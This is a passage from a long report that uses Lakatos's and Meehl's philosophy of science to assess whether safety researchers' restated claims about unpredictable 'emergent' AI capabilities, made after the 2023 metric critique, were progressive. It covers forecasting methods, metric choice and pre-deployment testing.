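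Counting a fact as new only if it was discovered after the theory gives odd results. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over fifty years when Einstein explained it, yet physicists regard it as some of the best early evidence for his theory. Lakatos faced the same difficulty with Bohr, whose 1913 theory implied a formula for hydrogen's spectral lines that Johann Balmer had found in 1885. He answered that Balmer's fact was about spectral lines while Bohr's was about energy levels, so Bohr's could count as new once his programme had proved successful. This answer lets Bohr's result count as a new fact, but it also makes it rather easy to present an old fact as a new one.

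In 1973 Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed counting a fact as new for a theory if explaining it was not part of the problem the theory was designed to solve. Lakatos accepted the amendment. John Worrall later emphasized whether scientists had used the fact to build the theory, for example to fix the value of a constant. Einstein's theory contains no constant that he could have adjusted to get 43 arcseconds, so Mercury's motion passes Worrall's test. It passes Zahar's less clearly. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso had calculated Mercury's motion from an earlier version of the theory and got 18 arcseconds, and Einstein later gave this failure as one of his reasons for dropping that version.

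The same dispute affects forecasts of what AI models can do. An advance forecast, fixed before anyone measures the larger model, is new on every definition. Many published "predictions" are backtests, in which researchers fit a curve to small models' scores and compare it with a large model's score that they could already look up. A backtest can pass Worrall's test, since the large model's score need not enter the formula. But researchers who know that score can try several metrics, curve shapes and selections of models, and report the combination that worked. They have then used the score even though it doesn't appear in the formula. So an advance forecast deserves much more weight than a backtest, and a backtest deserves more weight if the researchers first settled their method on other tasks.

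The order of publication also matters. Lakatos notes that the same theories and evidence can form a progressive series in one order and a degenerating series in another. If advocates of testing restated their claim after the relevant results were public, they cannot count those results as predictions made in advance.

### When a theory has earned the right to a defence

Lakatos described what a good repair looks like but gave less guidance on when a theory deserves one. The American psychologist Paul Meehl took up that question in a 1990 article, which the blog post *Appraising and Amending Theories* (2025) summarises and quotes at length. Meehl wrote the package behind a prediction as

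(T + Aₜ + Aᵢ + Cₚ + Cₙ) → (if O₁, then O₂).

T is the theory under test, Aₜ is the supporting theories, Aᵢ is the assumptions about instruments, Cₚ is the assumption that other things are equal, and Cₙ is the conditions of the experiment. If researchers observe O₁ without O₂, at least one item on the left of the formula is false. In their metric critique, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attacked part of Aᵢ, the assumption that a score like exact match shows how an ability changes with scale.

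According to Meehl, it is reasonable to keep a theory and blame something else for a failed prediction only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning a record of successful predictions that would have been a "damn strange coincidence" if it were badly wrong. Near misses also count if the prediction was risky enough. *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science* quotes a version of this argument in which he rejects all three kinds of ad hoc adjustment and allows others when the theory has "accumulated credit by strong successes".

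A correct prediction supports a theory more strongly when it rules out more outcomes. Meehl's example is a weather theory. Correctly predicting rain at some time next April gives the theory almost no support, naming the five days on which rain will fall gives it more, and giving the amounts as well gives it more still. He recommends measuring an error against the whole range of results that seemed possible. Suppose that one forecaster expects a new model to score above 50% on a test, another expects between 60% and 70%, and the model scores 72%. The second forecast was wrong, but it covered a tenth of the scale and missed by two points, so on Meehl's view it deserves more attention than the first, which was right.

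Meehl also warned against predictions that would come true under almost any theory. He observed that in psychology almost everything correlates with everything else. When he and David Lykken tested every pair of variables in one large dataset, 92% of the pairs had a statistically significant relationship. A correct prediction that two traits are related is therefore very weak evidence for the theory behind it. Similarly, larger AI models have done better than smaller ones on most tests, so a correct forecast that the next model will improve gives very little support to the theory that produced it.

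The claim that AI capabilities are unpredictable had few successful predictions behind it when Schaeffer and colleagues published their critique in 2023. Apart from Word in Context, its supporters relied mostly on curves plotted after the results were known, and they had not said in advance which abilities a careful forecaster would fail to predict. By Meehl's standard, defenders who repaired the claim after 2023 should have offered new predictions fairly soon.

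### Retreat, rescue and progress

Lakatos's two labels are too coarse for this dispute, because he would call a revision degenerating whether its authors honestly weakened their claim or made it impossible to test. We can call the first kind of revision a retreat and the second a rescue. A retreat loses content because it weakens the claim. A rescue keeps the claim at full strength by adding something that nobody can check. A progressive revision adds content that observers then confirm. The examples in the table are invented.

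| Revision | Mercury's orbit | The abilities of AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Retreat | Newton's laws hold for every planet except Mercury. | Some abilities are hard to forecast if testers count only complete successes. |
| Rescue | A hidden planet disturbs Mercury, and no instrument can detect it. | Small models lack the "real" ability, whatever a continuous metric shows. |
| Progress | A planet with a stated orbit disturbs Mercury, and astronomers find it. | Forecasts from continuous metrics will fail for a named kind of ability, and they do fail. |

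A scientist does nothing wrong by openly withdrawing part of a claim that critics have shown to be false or unsupported. Such a retreat is not progressive, because it adds nothing, but it is often the correct response to evidence. Any conclusion that needed the stronger claim now needs other support, and the scientist should say so. A retreat becomes misleading when people state the weaker claim in reply to critics but keep using the stronger one to argue for a policy.

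Most real revisions are mixed. Lakatos required a new version to keep the *unrefuted* content of the old one, so dropping a refuted part does not count against a revision. Schaeffer and colleagues' rescoring gave evidence against sudden jumps on a few tasks but did not settle whether exact-match scores can be forecast. Advocates who dropped the claim of jumps on those tasks but kept the claim of unpredictability would lose no unrefuted content. For the change to be progressive, they would still need to make a new prediction that was later confirmed.

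An ad hoc revision can also become progressive if someone finds an independent test for it. The claim that small models lack the "real" ability to add has no empirical content as long as the large models' success is the only sign of that ability. It would gain content if its defenders described beforehand how real addition differs from near misses, for example in how well a model adds numbers longer than any it has seen, and then found that difference between small and large models.

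### A core and a belt for the evaluation programme

Shevlane, Anderljung and their co-authors did not sort their assumptions this way, so this division is a reconstruction from their papers. The evaluation programme's hard core would contain three assumptions. The first is that some general-purpose models will be able to do things that enable severe harm. The second is that developers cannot learn everything a model can do from how they built it, so someone has to test the finished model. The third is that the results can arrive early enough to change how, or whether, a developer releases the model.

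The belt would contain the claim that capabilities are unpredictable, along with the more practical assumptions that the test tasks resemble the steps of a real attack, that elicitation brings out most of what a model can do, and that training computation is a fair guide to which models need testing. The programme also has something like a positive heuristic. Shevlane and colleagues expected early tests to miss things and recommended better elicitation and tasks of graded difficulty, much as Newton knew that treating planets as points was only a start.

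The unpredictability claim fits better in the belt than in the core, though this is open to dispute. Anderljung et al. and Shevlane et al. both give reasons for testing that do not depend on jumps with scale, and Shevlane et al. also thought forecasting worth trying. However, Anderljung et al. list the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" first among the difficulties for regulators, which suggests that they considered it fundamental. If the claim does belong to the core, the metric critique challenged the core itself, and the restatements look more like an attempt to protect the programme. The case for placing the claim in the belt would also be weaker if advocates had stopped recommending tests once they weakened it.

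No number of harmless models can refute the first assumption in the core, that some model will be dangerous. Lakatos allowed untestable statements in a core if they led researchers to testable and successful hypotheses in the belt, but the belt itself cannot rest on such statements. No observation made by a given date could refute the claim that "some abilities will surprise us." Ganguli and colleagues' impression that abilities jump in a minority of tasks, but not a tiny one, could become testable if someone specified the tasks, the forecasting method and the size of error that counts as a surprise.

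Lakatos also saw most tests as contests between at least two theories and the evidence. The rival here is the view that abilities improve smoothly and can be predicted with suitable metrics. Both sides expect exact-match scores to climb steeply, so a new steep curve favours neither. They disagree about whether a careful forecaster, using continuous metrics on smaller models, will be badly wrong about the next model. Such failures would support a restated claim of unpredictability, and a run of accurate forecasts would support its rival.

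On Lakatos's view, neither side can settle the matter by appealing to "the facts", because measurements also depend on assumptions. In 1815 the physician William Prout proposed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers (taking hydrogen as one), but careful chemists kept measuring chlorine at about 35.5. They assumed that chemical purification leaves a single kind of atom. Chlorine is actually a mixture of two kinds that they could not separate chemically, so the measurement did not refute Prout's idea as it had seemed to. The jumps of 2022 similarly depended on trusting exact match, and defenders of the original claim may in turn question edit distance. Lakatos advised trying to replace each assumption and keeping the combination that leads to the most confirmed new content.

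### How long a programme may wait

Paul Feyerabend, a close friend of Lakatos, objected that these standards never bind anyone, because a degenerating programme may always recover and Lakatos set no deadline for it to do so. If its members may wait ten years, Feyerabend asked, why not twenty? But a fixed limit would bring back the hasty rejections that Lakatos had criticised in Popper's followers. Their argument also lies behind Feyerabend's book *Against Method*. According to Motterlini (2013), Lakatos told Feyerabend in 1970 to write down his ideas and promised to publish a reply, but died in 1974 without having written it.

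Lakatos's own history of chemistry supports Feyerabend's point. He dates the fight over Prout's theory from 1815 to 1911 and says there was never a rational reason to abandon the theory. Elsewhere he answered that people may stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record in public, while journals and funders may refuse to support them. With this answer he conceded that an individual scientist cannot use his criteria to decide when to abandon a programme.

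The concession matters little here, because the question is whether a revision *was* progressive by a certain date. Its record can be poor in 2026 and improve later. Developers have also released several generations of larger models since 2023, so the restated claims could be tested more often than a nineteenth-century chemical theory could have been in the same time. Lakatos is less useful to a regulator who must decide this year.

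### Judging a practice by its predictions

Another objection is that pre-deployment testing is a safety practice, and people should judge safety practices by their costs and benefits. A blood bank that screens donations for infection does not have to show that its theory of disease has recently predicted new facts. Meehl made a similar allowance in *Appraising and Amending Theories*. He criticised the usual significance tests in psychology but accepted them for judging a technique such as a fertiliser, where people want to know whether it works and need not care about the theory behind it.

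The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that whether a theory looks rational depends on the problem its author was trying to solve. Descartes held that a fluid carries the planets around the Sun. This was a fairly reasonable explanation of their motion, and more reasonable if he also had to avoid contradicting the Church's teaching that the Earth does not move, because in his theory the Earth was at rest relative to the fluid around it. Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to explain a set of curves, while advocates of testing wanted to know what developers should do before releasing a model they did not fully understand. A weaker claim may have been enough for the advocates' purpose.

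The objection is right about the practice of testing, since a degenerating theory of emergence would not by itself show that testing is a mistake. However, advocates presented the claim that capabilities are unpredictable as a fact about AI models and used it as a premise. Anyone weighing the benefits of testing needs to estimate how often a new model will have a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. If that estimate rests on the claim, weakening the claim from "nobody can foresee these abilities" to "some of them are hard to foresee" should lower the estimate, even if testing remains worthwhile.

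## What safety researchers claimed after the critique

Replies to Schaeffer and colleagues began in May 2023, soon after their paper appeared, and the same few arguments recur in safety and policy documents up to 2026. Most of those who replied accepted that a continuous metric can turn an apparent jump into gradual improvement, but they disputed what this meant for forecasting.

### The replies from 2023 to 2026

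Jason Wei, who had led the 2022 survey, replied on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He granted that some tasks improve smoothly under a metric that gives partial credit, but thought that the all-or-nothing metric is often the one people care about. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he saw no use in giving it partial credit and considered any scheme for doing so arbitrary. He added that a smooth "surrogate" metric would be very valuable if it let researchers predict the all-or-nothing one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

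Wei also kept part of the original claim. On one task, writing words in a phonetic alphabet, the loss curve itself bends sharply as models grow, so the jump remains even with a continuous metric. On other tasks, performance gets worse over several model sizes and then improves sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, similarly concludes that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps.

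Two other explanations of the jumps did not persuade Wei. Critics had blamed the logarithmic axis for model size, so he redrew one plot on a linear axis and found the same rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters. They had also argued that any curve would look smooth if enough intermediate model sizes were tested. Wei thought this reasonable in theory, but argued that developers do not train models so close in size and that extending the flat part of a curve would still not predict the rise.

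He also writes in his post that researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with roughly a thousandth of its training computation, but that other behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computation.

In an appendix to their white paper, Anderljung and colleagues make both of Wei's main arguments, citing his post. The November 2023 version says that the critique does not "comprehensively" disprove emergent capabilities. They argue that the measures that matter are often all-or-nothing. With self-driving cars, for example, people care how often a car crashes. They add that even if a continuous measure could predict the all-or-nothing one, forecasters often do not know beforehand which continuous measure to use. They still want more research on prediction, and recommend that developers run small-scale experiments before training a new frontier model.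 The appendix does not discuss the strongest evidence against the 2022 argument, which was that GPT-3's smaller versions gave some exactly correct answers once Schaeffer and colleagues asked enough questions.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave the most careful version of the argument in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (December 2023), which compares a model to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get higher gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply as their average height approaches one metre. If the heights are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, an athlete who averages 90 centimetres clears the hurdle about 2% of the time, and one who averages 110 centimetres clears it about 98% of the time.

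Barak agrees that many published jumps disappear under another metric, but denies that all emergence is a mirage. Long reasoning requires many correct steps in a row, so the chance of success is something like p^L, with steps in place of tokens. We know the steps of an addition, but Barak argues that for many real tasks we may not know how to divide the work into simpler parts that improve predictably, especially before we have solved the task. Even someone who could forecast a model's loss precisely might therefore be unable to predict which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the computation can't.

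He had met this problem in his own research. He and his colleagues had trained networks to compute parities, that is, to tell whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd number of ones. During training, the error and the loss both dropped abruptly, while the network's weights on the relevant bits changed more gradually. But the researchers had to know which bits were relevant to find this gradual measure. The change also happened within one network's training, so it does not show that larger models will surprise people who have studied smaller ones.

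*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems in AI safety, cites Barak and says that gradual measures make learning predictable if researchers can identify the right one beforehand. The measure must also track the ability people want to forecast, because a curve can be easy to extend but have little to do with that ability.

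By the time CSET published its explainer in 2024, the dispute had reached the US Congress. The House Science Committee had written that the 2022 survey was "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". CSET was more moderate. It accepted that continuous metrics could help predict all-or-nothing scores, but pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had devised theirs after other researchers had found the jumps. Whether anyone could forecast a new model's performance was still unresolved.

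CSET also asked how the method would work for a dangerous ability. In an experiment by the research organisation RAND, groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. CSET asked whether any easily measured continuous score could show at what scale a future model would help significantly in such an experiment. It thought such a score might exist but would not be straightforward to develop.

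### The international reports and a concession from Google DeepMind

Governments that attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park commissioned a series of scientific reports, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (May 2024), describes disagreement about whether abilities appear gradually or suddenly and how far ahead anyone can predict them. It acknowledges the critique's point that other metrics may make apparent jumps predictable, and leaves open whether researchers will learn to predict the new capabilities of new models.

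*International AI Safety Report* (full edition, January 2025) defines emergent behaviour as the ability to act in ways that developers or users did not explicitly program or intend. The definition does not mention scale or suddenness. By this standard, most of what a language model does is emergent, including things its developers could easily have predicted. Wei had also listed the absence of explicit instruction as a reason emergence is notable, but he listed unpredictability as well.

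The latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February. It states that how and why models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*. The quoted sentence does not mention model size or sudden jumps, so it could be true even if Schaeffer and colleagues were right about every curve they examined.

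Researchers at Google DeepMind came closest to accepting the critique. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that dramatic jumps on individual tasks are rare and "may be better explained by measurement artifacts". It still describes performance on individual tasks as often unpredictable, even where the average over a benchmark is roughly predictable. The researchers therefore kept the distinction that Ganguli and colleagues drew in 2022 but gave up most of the evidence for sudden jumps.

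Some policy writers continued to make the original claim. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, written after the British government set up its AI Safety Institute, says that capabilities such as answering questions in Farsi can appear sharply and unexpectedly when developers scale models up, and does not mention the critique.

### Who speaks for the evaluation programme

Wei and Barak wrote as machine-learning researchers about how models behave. Barak's post does not discuss safety testing, and Wei mentions risks only at the end, as a reason to want better predictions. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, clearly belong to the evaluation programme, because they propose mandatory testing and base that proposal partly on the disputed claim. Google DeepMind also belongs to it, because it designs dangerous-capability evaluations, so the concession in its 2025 paper came from inside the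 programme.

CSET and the international reports are harder to classify. CSET mostly explains the evidence and asks for more research on measuring and predicting capabilities. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser to the 2026 report, more than 100 experts contributed, and the experts had full control of its content. Such a group includes people with no stake in any particular test. But the groups overlap; Rishi Bommasani, for example, discussed the arguments with Wei, gave feedback on Anderljung and colleagues' white paper, and co-wrote the 2026 report.

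Lakatos judged the changes that members of a programme make to their own assumptions. By that standard, a blog post by Wei became part of a revision of the evaluation programme only when Anderljung and colleagues used its arguments to defend their case for regulation.

Four claims recur in what safety researchers wrote after the critique: that only complete success matters, that nobody knows the right surrogate metric in advance, that abilities grow after testing, and that benchmarks do not predict harm. The grouping is this report's reconstruction, as are the tests proposed for each claim below.

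### Only complete success matters

Wei's example of a sum and Anderljung and colleagues' example of self-driving cars both support the claim that all-or-nothing success is what matters in practice. CSET agrees that a model which can almost perform a task is not much more useful than one which cannot perform it at all. It also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues never disputed the practical importance of all-or-nothing scores.

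Unlike the 2022 claim, which was about what larger models would do, this one is about which score people should care about, so it cannot show that the score is hard to predict. The car example even suggests the opposite, because crashes per million kilometres can fall gradually, and engineers can count near misses and emergency braking long before they have seen enough crashes to estimate a rate.

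A testable version of the claim is that a model gives an attacker little help until it can complete the harmful task. This is plausible for a model that works alone, because a model that fails at the last step of a break-in steals nothing. It is less plausible for a model that assists a person, who may be able to correct its mistakes or do the missing step. Researchers in the RAND experiment scored the attack plans, which suggests that the amount of help a model gives with such a task can vary.

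### Nobody knows the right surrogate in advance

The argument about surrogate metrics is closest to the 2022 claim. Anderljung and colleagues ask when one wrong answer to a mathematical question is "less wrong" than another. If the question is 12 ÷ 4, a model that answers 48 has multiplied when it should have divided, while a model that answers 5 is numerically much closer but may have no method. If a small model answers 5 and the next larger model in its family answers 48, performance has worsened by numerical distance but perhaps improved by choice of method. The two metrics would lead to different forecasts for the next model.

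Knowing the steps does not guarantee a good forecast either. The *International AI Safety Report* describes two studies in which errors increased with the number of reasoning steps faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. The formula p^L assumes a constant rate, so a forecaster who estimated p from short problems would overestimate the model's accuracy on long ones. In these cases, using the surrogate would lead to a false alarm about a dangerous ability, or at least an early one.

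Unlike the 2022 claim, this one does not require a jump under every reasonable metric. It is consistent with the possibility that every ability may have a smooth curve, and it predicts that forecasters will often fail to find the right curve in time. This explains more specifically why forecasts fail, but it could also be used to explain away any result, because a defender can attribute each failed forecast to the difficulty of choosing a metric and each successful one to an unusually simple task. Defenders can avoid this only by saying beforehand which tasks are too complicated to forecast.

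Wei makes a stronger claim than Barak about the limits of forecasting. If forecasters cannot predict a behaviour from a model with half the computation, they presumably cannot predict it from one with a tenth, so a failed forecast across a factor of ten would support Barak's claim but not Wei's. Wei also compares different quantities. His thousandfold figure concerns loss, whereas his twofold figure appears to concern task scores that stay flat in smaller models. The comparison therefore does not show that a good surrogate would fail across a factor of two.

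The practical difference between the two figures is large. The *International AI Safety Report* estimates that the computation used to pre-train leading models has recently grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, it doubles in six months and increases tenfold in about twenty months. If Wei is right about a dangerous ability, tests on a leading model from six months earlier might give no warning of it. If Barak's doubt is justified, tests on a model that recent could still give useful warning, but tests on one almost two years old could not.

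Both writers hedge. Wei mentions "other behaviors" without listing them, and Barak says only that we "may not" be able to predict. A single forecast could not refute either claim or do much to support it, so the evidence has to come from forecasts of many tasks.

### Abilities grow after testing

Anderljung and colleagues had argued separately in the body of their white paper that further training, new prompts and new tools can make a model more capable after its developer has tested it. Users can also have another model search for better prompts, or build the model into a larger program. Anderljung and colleagues compare a model with new tools to a carpenter, whose abilities also depend on the tools available.

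According to the interim report of 2024, many techniques applied after the main training run improved a model's score on a given benchmark by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would. With computation growing fourfold a year, increases of that size take roughly 14 and 26 months. The techniques also cost far less than training a new model, so many more people can use them. The 2025 report adds that the original developer's tests did not cover such improvements.

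*International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update published in October 2025, attributes significant recent gains to training models to reason step by step and to giving them more computing power when they answer. Developers can test the effects of the training before release, but the effects of extra computing power are harder to test because a user who can pay for more of it may get better answers than the testers did.

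This claim does not answer the metric critique. Schaeffer and colleagues studied how performance changes across models of different sizes, while Anderljung and colleagues describe how one model's performance changes over time. Both could be right. One observation in Wei's post connects the two. He writes that asking small models to reason step by step makes their answers worse, while the same prompt greatly improves the answers of large models. A researcher who tried the technique on small models would therefore have misjudged what it could do for a large one.

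The claim is also a problem for pre-deployment testing. Anderljung and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people to discover some of the things it can do. If so, any test before release will miss some abilities. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that developers should also monitor released models and repeat the assessment when they learn something important. CFG uses the same quotation to argue that tests for particular capabilities are not enough protection, and recommends other measures such as liability rules and hardware controls.

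### Benchmarks do not predict harm

CSET argues that even a perfect forecast of a benchmark score might do little to help policymakers judge danger, and suggests that a model's effects on the world may be harder to predict than its scores. The interim report gives as reasons that developers had accidentally trained some models on the test answers, and that models sometimes did well by remembering patterns without being able to reason about new cases. The 2025 report adds that multiple-choice tests may not show how much a model helps a person, and that no common standard existed for measuring such help.

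By 2026, Bengio and colleagues were using the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict usefulness or risk, Computer Weekly reports. According to a longer Computer Weekly article, they also write that the social impact of a given level of capability depends on how people use the systems and how others respond. In the case of biological weapons, for example, AI systems can produce laboratory instructions and help solve experimental problems, according to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*. How much this raises the real risk remains very uncertain, because making such weapons also involves practical obstacles.

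The 2022 claim was about predicting a model's score from its size, whereas this one is about predicting harm from the score. A score can overstate or understate the danger. A model that memorised the answers to a biology test is less dangerous than its score suggests, while one that fails a multiple-choice exam might still guide a patient user through a procedure. The claim therefore gives no general reason to expect models to be more dangerous than their scores suggest.

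It also applies to the programme's own evaluations, whose tasks only stand in for a real attack. Anyone who rejects ordinary benchmarks as evidence about harm has to show that these tasks are better evidence. Catastrophes are too rare for researchers to check this directly, but they can compare test scores with the results of controlled trials in which people attempt a difficult task with and without a model, or with less harmful incidents.

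### What would count for and against each claim

| Claim | Change from the 2022 claim | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only complete success matters | Concerns which score to care about and predicts nothing about scale | Models that fail only at the last step of a harmful task give attackers almost no help | Models that seldom complete the task still help people noticeably |
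| Nobody knows the right surrogate in advance | Gives up the need for a jump under every metric and keeps the failure of forecasts | Forecasts miss badly when researchers fix the metric beforehand, even if a better metric turns up later | Such forecasts come close on most tasks, including complicated ones |
| The same claim with Wei's figure | Limits forecasts of some behaviours to less than a factor of two in computation | Forecasts for tasks named beforehand fail even from models with half the computation | Forecasts for those tasks succeed from models with half the computation or less |
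| The same claim with Barak's figure | Doubts forecasts across a factor of ten | Forecasters predict the loss well but cannot say which new tasks the larger model will solve | Forecasters correctly name most of the newly solved tasks from models with a tenth of the computation |
| Abilities grow after testing | Concerns one model over time instead of models of different sizes | New prompts, tools or training lift a released model far above its scores before release | Careful elicitation before release leaves little to discover, or developers forecast the later gains |
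| Benchmarks do not predict harm | Concerns the step from score to harm instead of the step from size to score | Models with similar scores differ greatly in how much they help people in controlled trials | Scores reliably rank models by the help they give or by the incidents they cause |

The writers did not say how large an error would count as a bad miss or how many tasks would count as "most." By Meehl's standard, how serious a miss is depends on how widely the scores could plausibly have varied.

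A single surprise may also fit more than one row. Suppose a new model beats a forecast made from smaller models, but its developer trained it, unlike the smaller ones, to reason at length before answering. The forecaster may have chosen a poor surrogate, or chosen a good one but missed the effect of the new training. To tell which, researchers would have to test the small and large models with the same prompts, tools and kind of training, then measure separately how much the new method adds.

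## The case that the restatement was progressive

Nobody seems to have defended the restated claims in Lakatos's terms, so this section reconstructs the strongest case from what Wei, Anderljung and others wrote. The argument is that defenders did not invent their reply to escape the critique by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, because researchers had published the reply's main points a year earlier. Wei also took a risk by describing a result that would show the critics were right about prediction. Finally, the restated claims gave researchers a task, forecasting all-or-nothing scores before the larger model exists, and several groups have attempted it. If all this is correct, defenders added content to the claim by following a plan of research, as Lakatos required.

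### What researchers had already published in 2022

The 2022 BIG-Bench paper identified the effect of the metric before the 2023 critique did. According to Wei, it showed that the log-probability of the correct answer improves smoothly as models grow. Berti and colleagues report that the abrupt leaps in BIG-Bench scores disappeared under metrics that give partial credit, and they describe the critique as an extension of this work. The critics' later paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), cites both the BIG-Bench paper and the critique for the finding that unpredictable changes can be artifacts of researchers' choices.

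Wei and colleagues confirmed the BIG-Bench result by measuring loss on six tasks themselves, and concluded that improvements in small models "can be masked by such downstream metrics". That conclusion and their warning about exact match make up most of the metric critique in outline.

An appendix to the survey also contains early evidence for an explanation the critics gave later. For three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues plotted the average log-probability of the correct and the incorrect answers. The two moved together among smaller models and separated at about the size where accuracy rose. In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues identified the probability that models give to wrong answers as a main reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A model can give more probability to the right answer and still get the question wrong if the probability it gives to one wrong answer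 grows even faster. The 2022 plots are weak evidence for this explanation, since one of the tasks had only 32 questions, and Wei and colleagues did not draw the later conclusion from them.

This history answers well the charge that defenders invented the point about metrics when they needed it. But it also means they cannot count the point as new content in 2023. Wei's reply mostly repeats findings from the 2022 survey, including its failure to predict the jumps from the loss. The reply's most prominent addition, that exact match is often the score people care about, yields no predictions.

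A defender might answer that the claim had allowed for the effect of metrics from the start, so there was no revision to judge. That may be true of Wei, but it is less convincing for the evaluation programme, because Anderljung and colleagues first published their white paper after the critique and discuss the choice of metric in an appendix that responds to it.

The 2022 survey also contains a more specific prediction than Wei's reply does. Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks, including chess and difficult mathematics, on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They called such tasks "prime candidates for future emergence". Researchers could check this list against later models, but the prediction was weak, because a "candidate" may or may not succeed and larger models usually improve anyway. Wei and colleagues could have strengthened it by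 predicting that no measurement on smaller models would show in advance which tasks would be next. Instead, Wei wrote in 2023 only that further scaling "can be expected to elicit more emergent abilities", without naming any.

### What would have proved Wei wrong

Wei describes an experiment that could settle the dispute over surrogate metrics. Researchers would measure the loss and accuracy of several small models, forecast the loss of a large one, and convert that forecast into an exact-match score. He calls it "an open question" whether this would work, and says that a smooth metric that predicted the more important score would be "very significant". He adds that a good answer would include how well forecasters could tell when the score would rise.

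A defender would say that Wei's reply was not ad hoc, because he told his critics which result would change the conclusion, and they could look for it.

However, Wei left the question open, and an open question is compatible with either answer. If the experiment succeeded, he would have the forecasting method he said he wanted, and if it failed, his caution would look justified. He deserves credit for being open to refutation, but he did not make a prediction. Le Verrier, by contrast, calculated where Neptune should be, and finding no planet there would have counted against him.

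Wei did rule out some results elsewhere in the post. He claims that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the computation, which would be a strong prediction if he had said which behaviours. He is more specific about tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. He doubts that changing the metric or the plot would make these curves "appear smooth or predictable". One example, from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among OpenAI's smaller models, performance had fallen as size increased, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

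This is probably the riskiest statement in the reply. Wei's doubt would be wrong if someone found a metric on which the smaller models' scores gave warning of the reversal. But he had already seen the curves fall and rise, so his only prediction was that other metrics would fail to explain them. He also expressed only doubt, and only about a few tasks. By Meehl's standard, the statement earns some credit, but not much.

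The restated claims came closest to a confirmed prediction in the critics' own later work. Wei had written in 2023 that he knew of no substantial evidence that smooth metrics could predict multiple-choice scores. A year later, Schaeffer and colleagues, who had expected metrics to explain the jumps, reported that continuous metrics such as the Brier score are not enough to restore predictability on multiple-choice tests. They also acknowledged Wei's argument against them that emergence in all-or-nothing scores is important because those scores often best reflect real-world usefulness.

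This result gives the restated claim only limited support, for two reasons. First, Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely scores followed training computation across existing models, and they acknowledge that they did not test any forecasts, even by backtesting. Second, anyone who had read the 2022 survey would have expected the result without the restated claim.

When Wei wrote, there was already some evidence that abilities could be predicted. He describes OpenAI's success with GPT-4 as a forecast of loss, but OpenAI had also forecast how often GPT-4 would write code that passed a set of tests, which is an all-or-nothing score. OpenAI used the average logarithm of the pass rate as a surrogate and registered the forecast before training finished. It left out the 15 hardest problems. The method works only for problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, so it could not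 predict when an ability would appear in a family of models that had never shown it. Still, the forecast partly answered a question that Wei called open.

### Who started the forecasting research

The argument from the positive heuristic is that the restated claims not only survived criticism but also gave researchers a direction for further work. This has some merit, since Shevlane and colleagues recommended trying to forecast the results of a planned training run, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted more research on prediction. Several groups worked on forecasting scores in 2023 and 2024, with mixed results. But the programme deserves credit for their work only if its claims guided it.

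OpenAI's project came first. The company published it in March 2023, before the critique, so it cannot have been a response to the restatement. OpenAI's main motive was engineering. It explains that developers cannot extensively tune a very large model for each training run, so they need methods that behave predictably at different sizes. But OpenAI also called accurate prediction of capabilities "important for safety", planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before training large models, and hoped that others would do the same. Some of its staff co-wrote Shevlane and colleagues' paper, so this project has the closest ties to the evaluation programme.

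In October 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University and other Chinese institutions published *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which they present as the first systematic attempt to verify the predictable scaling that OpenAI had described. They agreed with the metric critique that ordinary tests are too coarse to register what small models can do. But they rejected its proposal to change the metric, for much the same reason Wei gave, which is that a smoother score does not explain a sudden rise in exact match. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question until an answer passes, up to 100,000 times. If the first correct answer comes on the 20,000th attempt, the estimated success rate is 1 in 20,000.

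This precision allowed them to define emergence in a way that others can test. If errors follow the scaling law assumed in the metric critique, the success rate is exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants for the task. The quantity −log(success rate) then shrinks by the same factor each time the model becomes ten times larger. Hu and colleagues speak of "accelerated emergence" when it shrinks by a larger factor at each step. (Formally, log(−log(success rate)) is then a concave function of log N.)

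If answers are again ten tokens long and the loss halves with each tenfold increase in parameters, the success rate rises from 0.1% to 3% and then to 18%. If −log(success rate) instead fell to a quarter of its previous value at the second step, the third model would score 42%.

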